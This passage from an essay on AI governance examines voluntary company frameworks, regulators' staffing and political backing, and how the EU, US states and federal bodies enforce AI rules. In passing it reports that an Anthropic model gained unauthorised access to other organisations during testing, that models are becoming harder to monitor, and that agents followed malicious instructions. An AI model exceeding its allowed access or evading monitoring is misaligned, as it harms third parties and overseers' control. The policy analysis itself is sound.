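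Anthropic's case is easier to trace because the relevant rules are public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic stated that it had met its threshold for automated research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because version 3.4 of the rules counts an expected doubling in the rate of progress as well as an observed one.

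Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to security research, fuller records of its AI development, alignment assessments and better testing of its filters, but does not require a delay. The two promises that can require one apply only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards, and Amodei did not present the delay as following from either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls the company's recent steps voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time.

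Management discretion therefore explains the delay better than any written duty. Nine months after dropping its implied promise to pause, Anthropic chose a limited pause that its framework did not require, an option that version 3.1 had expressly kept open. The framework may have influenced how the company used the time, since it recommends better protection for model weights and better alignment for models at this threshold. Because of the framework, Anthropic also already had staff and procedures for judging whether it was ready.

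This is evidence that a company will sometimes do more than its rules require, but weaker evidence that outsiders can rely on its judgement. Anthropic used its discretion to stop without waiting for an agreed trigger, and it can use the same discretion to start again in January even if its security has not improved enough. Amodei rejects a general pause but wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Lifland agrees that government should be able to block models. He expects bitter disputes over individual decisions but considers this better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own activities.

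Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The delayed training run is due to begin the same month. If the company first publishes the security and alignment standard that the run must meet, and lets an outside assessor report whether the run meets it, outsiders will be able to check a rule instead of relying on the managers' private judgement. If training resumes without these steps, they will not know what the six-week delay achieved.

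## Regulators without the staff or political backing to act

Most remedies for the weaknesses described so far depend on a public authority to reject vague safety rules, assign assessors the company did not choose, or lower compute thresholds that no longer cover the strongest models. A regulator with the legal power to do this may still fail to act because it has too few qualified staff or because politicians would punish it for trying.

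### A licence from politicians

Black and Baldwin call political backing a regulator's "political licence", a phrase adapted from research on factories, which need their neighbours' tolerance as well as a permit. A regulator needs politicians to defend it when it acts aggressively against firms, especially if the industry is making a lot of money. In February 2009, the chairman of the Financial Services Authority (FSA) and the Governor of the Bank of England both told Members of Parliament how much political and market hostility they would have faced if they had reined in the banks during the boom.

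Risk-based regulation makes this dependence worse. Suppose a regulator has enough inspectors for 300 of its 3,000 sites and publishes a framework saying it will visit the 300 with the highest scores. If one of the other 2,700 pollutes a river, journalists can find the document showing that the regulator chose not to inspect it. A regulator that picked its 300 sites by habit would have missed the polluter just as easily, but would have left less evidence of its choice. Black and Baldwin point out that the public expects protection from everything, while a regulator that publishes a framework admits it has to be selective.

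The need for support also affects which risks a regulator focuses on. Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation*, report that Ireland's environmental regulator prioritizes bad smells because they produce so many complaints. Legal powers have a similar effect. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, American officials knew that new offshore drilling methods carried significant environmental risks, but they had no rules for those methods, so in practice their agency did not treat the danger as a risk.

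### Risk as a defence against blame

A regulator can also use the language of risk to protect itself. *A Theory of Risk Colonization* (2006), by Henry Rothstein and colleagues, distinguishes risks to society from risks to the institution that manages them, such as lawsuits, bad publicity and loss of budget. An agency that has defined some level of harm as acceptable can answer critics after an accident by showing that it followed its method. Ministers can use the same language to present budget cuts as better targeting.

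In 2006 Gordon Brown, then the minister in charge of Britain's finances, proposed applying risk to the decision "as to whether to regulate at all", according to *Mobilizing risk* (Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues, 2015). The study compared British regulation of workplace safety and food safety, using policy documents and about twenty interviews. But it found that pressure from ministers to deregulate explained the spread of risk-based methods much less well than officials' own beliefs did. Officials wanted to act proportionately, set priorities and deflect blame, and they copied methods from private companies.

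The two regimes also differ in how easily businesses and regulators can deflect blame. British employers must protect workers only "so far as is reasonably practicable", so a death at work does not by itself prove that an employer broke the law. For almost 150 years, food businesses have had a much stricter duty not to sell food that is injurious to health. AI safety frameworks resemble the workplace rule. A company that promises to "sufficiently minimize" a risk can argue after a disaster that it did so, and a regulator that accepted the promise can defend itself the same way.

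### The Royal Bank of Scotland

The FSA's own report, *The Failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), is the most detailed account of a risk-based regulator that lacked both staff and political support. The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), briefly one of the largest banks in the world, helped to buy the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in October 2007, when it had too little capital and too much short-term borrowing. A year later it was close to collapse, and the British government eventually put £45.5 billion into it.

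The FSA had assigned RBS a core team of fewer than ten people. Its approach was to check that the bank had suitable managers, committees and controls, and to rely on them to run the business sensibly. Supervisors therefore spent little time on the quality of the bank's loans or the risk that its funding would run out. Baldwin and Black cite the report for another cause, which is that the FSA was busy with immediate problems, such as the mis-selling of financial products to the public, and gave little attention to a bank failure it considered improbable.

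The political climate discouraged tougher supervision. Ministers praised "light touch" regulation as an advantage for London over New York, and the law required the FSA to consider Britain's competitive position. In May 2005 the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, complained publicly that respectable companies found the FSA "hugely inhibiting". Its chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote to defend the agency, arguing in part that it used only a fraction of the resources that American regulators devoted to banks of similar size. The small staff he presented as a strength was later one of the report's main criticisms.

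The FSA had a motive to share the blame with politicians, and it published the full report only after a much shorter statement angered the public and Parliament. The report also holds the bank's managers and board primarily responsible. But McCarthy wrote his letter before the crisis, so it is good evidence that the pressure was real and that the FSA's leaders had adapted to it.

### Inspection cuts in Britain and Ontario

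In March 2011 the British government announced that the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces, would cut its unprompted inspections by a third, or about 11,000 a year. It justified the cut as a way to concentrate on high-risk work. Agriculture was among the industries that lost routine inspections, even though it had one of the worst death rates of any industry. The government accepted that farming was dangerous but thought inspecting farms did little good.

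The number of workers killed in accidents fell from roughly 170 in the year before the change to about 140 four years later, continuing a long decline. This suggests that the inspectorate could make fewer visits without an obvious increase in fatal accidents. But the figures are weak evidence about diseases caused by dust or asbestos, which can take decades to appear.

In the late 1990s the Canadian province of Ontario cut more than 750 jobs at its environment ministry, and the ministry's inspections of municipal water systems roughly halved in five years. Ministers had been warned that the cuts could endanger health but believed the risks were manageable, although nobody had assessed them. In May 2000 heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into a well at Walkerton, a town of about 5,000 people. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill.

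Dennis O'Connor, the judge who led the public inquiry, put much of the blame on the men who ran the waterworks, who had added too little chlorine for years and falsified their records. The ministry had last inspected the system in February 1998 and had not followed up the problems it found. O'Connor concluded that the cuts had made the ministry less likely to discover the low chlorine and false records. Ontario used the word "risk" without doing the assessment that was supposed to justify it, whereas Britain at least explained which workplaces it would stop visiting and why.

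### The AI Office begins work

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and request access to them (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation in California.

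The unit that uses these powers had 36 staff when the powers took effect, but the Associated Press reported that the office was adding 38 people (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). If 36 officials divided their time equally among ten companies with top-tier models, each company would have fewer than four people watching it, which is no better than the FSA managed at RBS. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, reports that eight research organisations asked for 160 staff by 2030, which would mean 16 for each of the ten companies. Until then, according to the item, the office will probably respond mostly to complaints instead of checking companies systematically.

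The office still started quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, had found the office's approach very cooperative before August. In the requests, the office asked developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another and then fine it for not answering.

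Two sets of incidents in the summer were a harder test. Besides OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

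By 6 December the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not yet announced a fine, a restriction or a finding that either company had broken the law.

The office may also lack the legal power to act. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told Euronews that the Act therefore does not cover the summer's incidents. If they are right, the office is like the American drilling officials, who knew about a danger but had no rule to apply to it. The Commission could reply that a failure to contain a model during testing is evidence of how well its maker manages the risks of the models it sells. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes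 the dispute as a test of the law's limits.

Formal requests can also make firms less cooperative. Black and Baldwin quote an Australian lawyer on two financial regulators, one known for close supervision and the other for penalties. The lawyer said that firms give the first what it asks for, but when the second asks, "they call their lawyers". The AI Office needs companies to volunteer information about dangers it does not know how to ask about, and they may volunteer less when they expect a fine.

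### Whether Europe's politicians will stand behind it

The AI Office currently has more visible political support than the FSA had in 2005, when a British minister would probably not have asked banks to slow down. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A few days later, the Commission's president called for frontier models to be developed at a controlled pace (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

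This support followed the summer's incidents and could fade as memory of them does. President Trump also resists international AI rules and has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", and critics inside the EU complain that enforcement is slow and short of staff (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Nearly all the companies with the strongest models available in Europe are American, so a large fine or a recall would probably become a trade dispute. A regulator can survive such a dispute if the Commission's leaders think it is worth having. The FSA's leaders doubted their government would support them even against British banks.

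### The delay of the high-risk duties

Europe has been much less firm about high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for stand-alone systems by sixteen months, to December 2027. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed a delay, a few months after more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause.

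There was a good case for postponement. The European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that turn the Act's general requirements into ones an engineer can check, and many member states were late in appointing authorities to enforce the Act. Without standards, a large company can pay lawyers to guess what the law requires, but a company with twenty employees may have to abandon the product. According to Uuk, the Commission was still collecting comments in November 2026 on a draft template for assessing a system's effect on fundamental rights. If the duty to carry out this assessment had applied from August, organisations would have had to do it without the template they will later have to use.

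If a biased system rejects a job applicant in 2026, the delay means that the applicant gets none of the protection the original timetable promised. Companies have also learned that they can move a deadline, which gives them a reason to postpone preparations and ask for another delay. If the Commission enforces the new dates even while some standards are missing, that would be the strongest sign that the delay was only about readiness.

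The choice of what to delay was a kind of risk-based regulation. The EU postponed duties that affect thousands of firms and kept the August date for the few companies that build the most capable models. This was a sensible use of 36 people, although national authorities, not the AI Office, will do much of the work on high-risk systems. The choice also put more dramatic dangers ahead of discrimination once again.

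### States, Washington and the power to test

In California, the Office of Emergency Services, the Department of Technology and the Attorney General share the work under SB 53. All three existed long before frontier AI, and the statute gives none of them the right to enter a company and test a model. California could therefore receive a well-written but mistaken risk summary and have no evidence to challenge it with. New York's new office should have steadier funding because it does not rely on the state budget alone. It can also draw on the experience of the financial supervisor that houses it.

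By contrast, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, can test models but has no general power to require developers to provide them. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024, while Britain started its equivalent body with £100 million.

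| Body | Can it demand evidence? | Can it stop a release? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, including access to models | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Few staff, and doubt about its reach over testing |
| California's three bodies | They receive the reports that the law requires | No | No right to test models |
| New York's new office | It will receive reports and can make rules | No | Starts in January 2027 |
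| Federal testing centre | Only if the company agrees | No | Depends on companies' cooperation |
| Federal Trade Commission | Yes, by subpoena | Not directly | Its task is consumer protection, not model safety |

State officials also have to consider whether the federal government will let them act. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and put some of their federal broadband money at risk. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 remains in force. But a state that expects a federal lawsuit has a reason to choose its first case cautiously, or to leave a doubtful violation alone. This could explain California's silence about GPT-5.3-Codex,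 but so could simpler reasons.

The Federal Trade Commission has moved faster than either state. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

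These inquiries do not depend on any law about frontier AI. The commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff wrote to each other. This comparison is much like the one that would reveal an understated risk. But the commission can punish a false reassurance much more easily than an honest mistake, and it has little basis for a case against a company that promises nothing.

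The FTC's independence is also in doubt. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. An agency that answers closely to the president may pursue companies he dislikes and spare others, so political backing helps it regulate only if that backing doesn't depend on which company it investigates.

### How far behind the regulators are

Before 2008, investment banks employed physicists and mathematicians to design financial products and model their risks. Black and Baldwin report criticism that supervisors were poorly equipped to evaluate this work in depth. Supervisors also trusted credit rating agencies and the market to catch what they missed, so their lack of expertise seemed less urgent to them than it should have.

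AI regulators have a similar shortage of staff but less cause for false reassurance, since nobody in the AI Office can suppose that a market price shows whether a model is safe. On loss of control, the gap in expertise between regulators and companies is narrower than in banking, because the companies' own researchers have no settled way to measure it and outside specialists can sometimes match them. The gap in information is wider, because banks had to send their supervisors regular figures in a standard form, while AI companies decide what most officials see of their internal models. An open letter described by Uuk objects that the Act's most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check figures such as training compute and test results.

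A staff shortage is easier to fix when there are few companies to supervise. The FSA supervised about 29,000 firms, whereas perhaps a dozen companies build the most capable AI models. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. At that rate, 36 officials could run 14 such assessments at once if they did nothing else and had the same access and skill. They do have other work, but the calculation suggests that a few dozen more specialists would make a real difference, as they could not have done for the inspection of English farms.

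Public concern about AI is a further advantage. Before the financial crisis, few voters cared how much capital RBS held. In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of worries about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys cited by the Financial Times. Such concern can give a regulator the political backing to act before a catastrophe rather than after one. It can also push officials towards whatever is in the news, just as complaints in Ireland pushed them towards dealing with smells.

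However, OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models between the first European requests in August and the possible investigations in December. A bank's loans change slowly enough that a two-year inquiry is still relevant when it ends, but a finding about an AI model may arrive after the company has replaced it. The AI Office would do better to examine how a company contains and tests all its models than to reach a perfect verdict on one.

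### Contradicting a company

The clearest proof that a regulator can do its job would be winning a public disagreement with a company. The regulator would have to obtain evidence the company had not chosen, and conclude that a named model was more dangerous, or less well protected, than the company had claimed. The company would then have to delay the model or strengthen its safeguards while still believing it had been right. A change the company had already planned would be much weaker proof.

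No AI regulator has yet done this to a company's assessment of catastrophic risk. The AI Office came closest when it rejected the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic as insufficient, but it did so because information was missing, without judging how dangerous their models are. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic, but it is a private organisation that Anthropic invited.

Government testers have shown that they can find things a company missed. In 2025 the American testing centre discovered two new weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take control of it, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That September, the centre reported that agents built on the most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were on average twelve times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. Both cases show technical skill, but neither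 required political courage, because OpenAI had asked for the help and DeepSeek had no political allies in Washington.

Italy's data protection authority offers a better precedent. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. The regulator did not specialise in AI and had far less technical expertise than OpenAI, but it had a clear legal power, a definite list of demands and a government that did not overrule it. Catastrophic risk is harder to judge than a missing privacy notice, but a regulator could begin with demands that are almost as definite, such as requiring a test environment that an outside team has tried and failed to escape.
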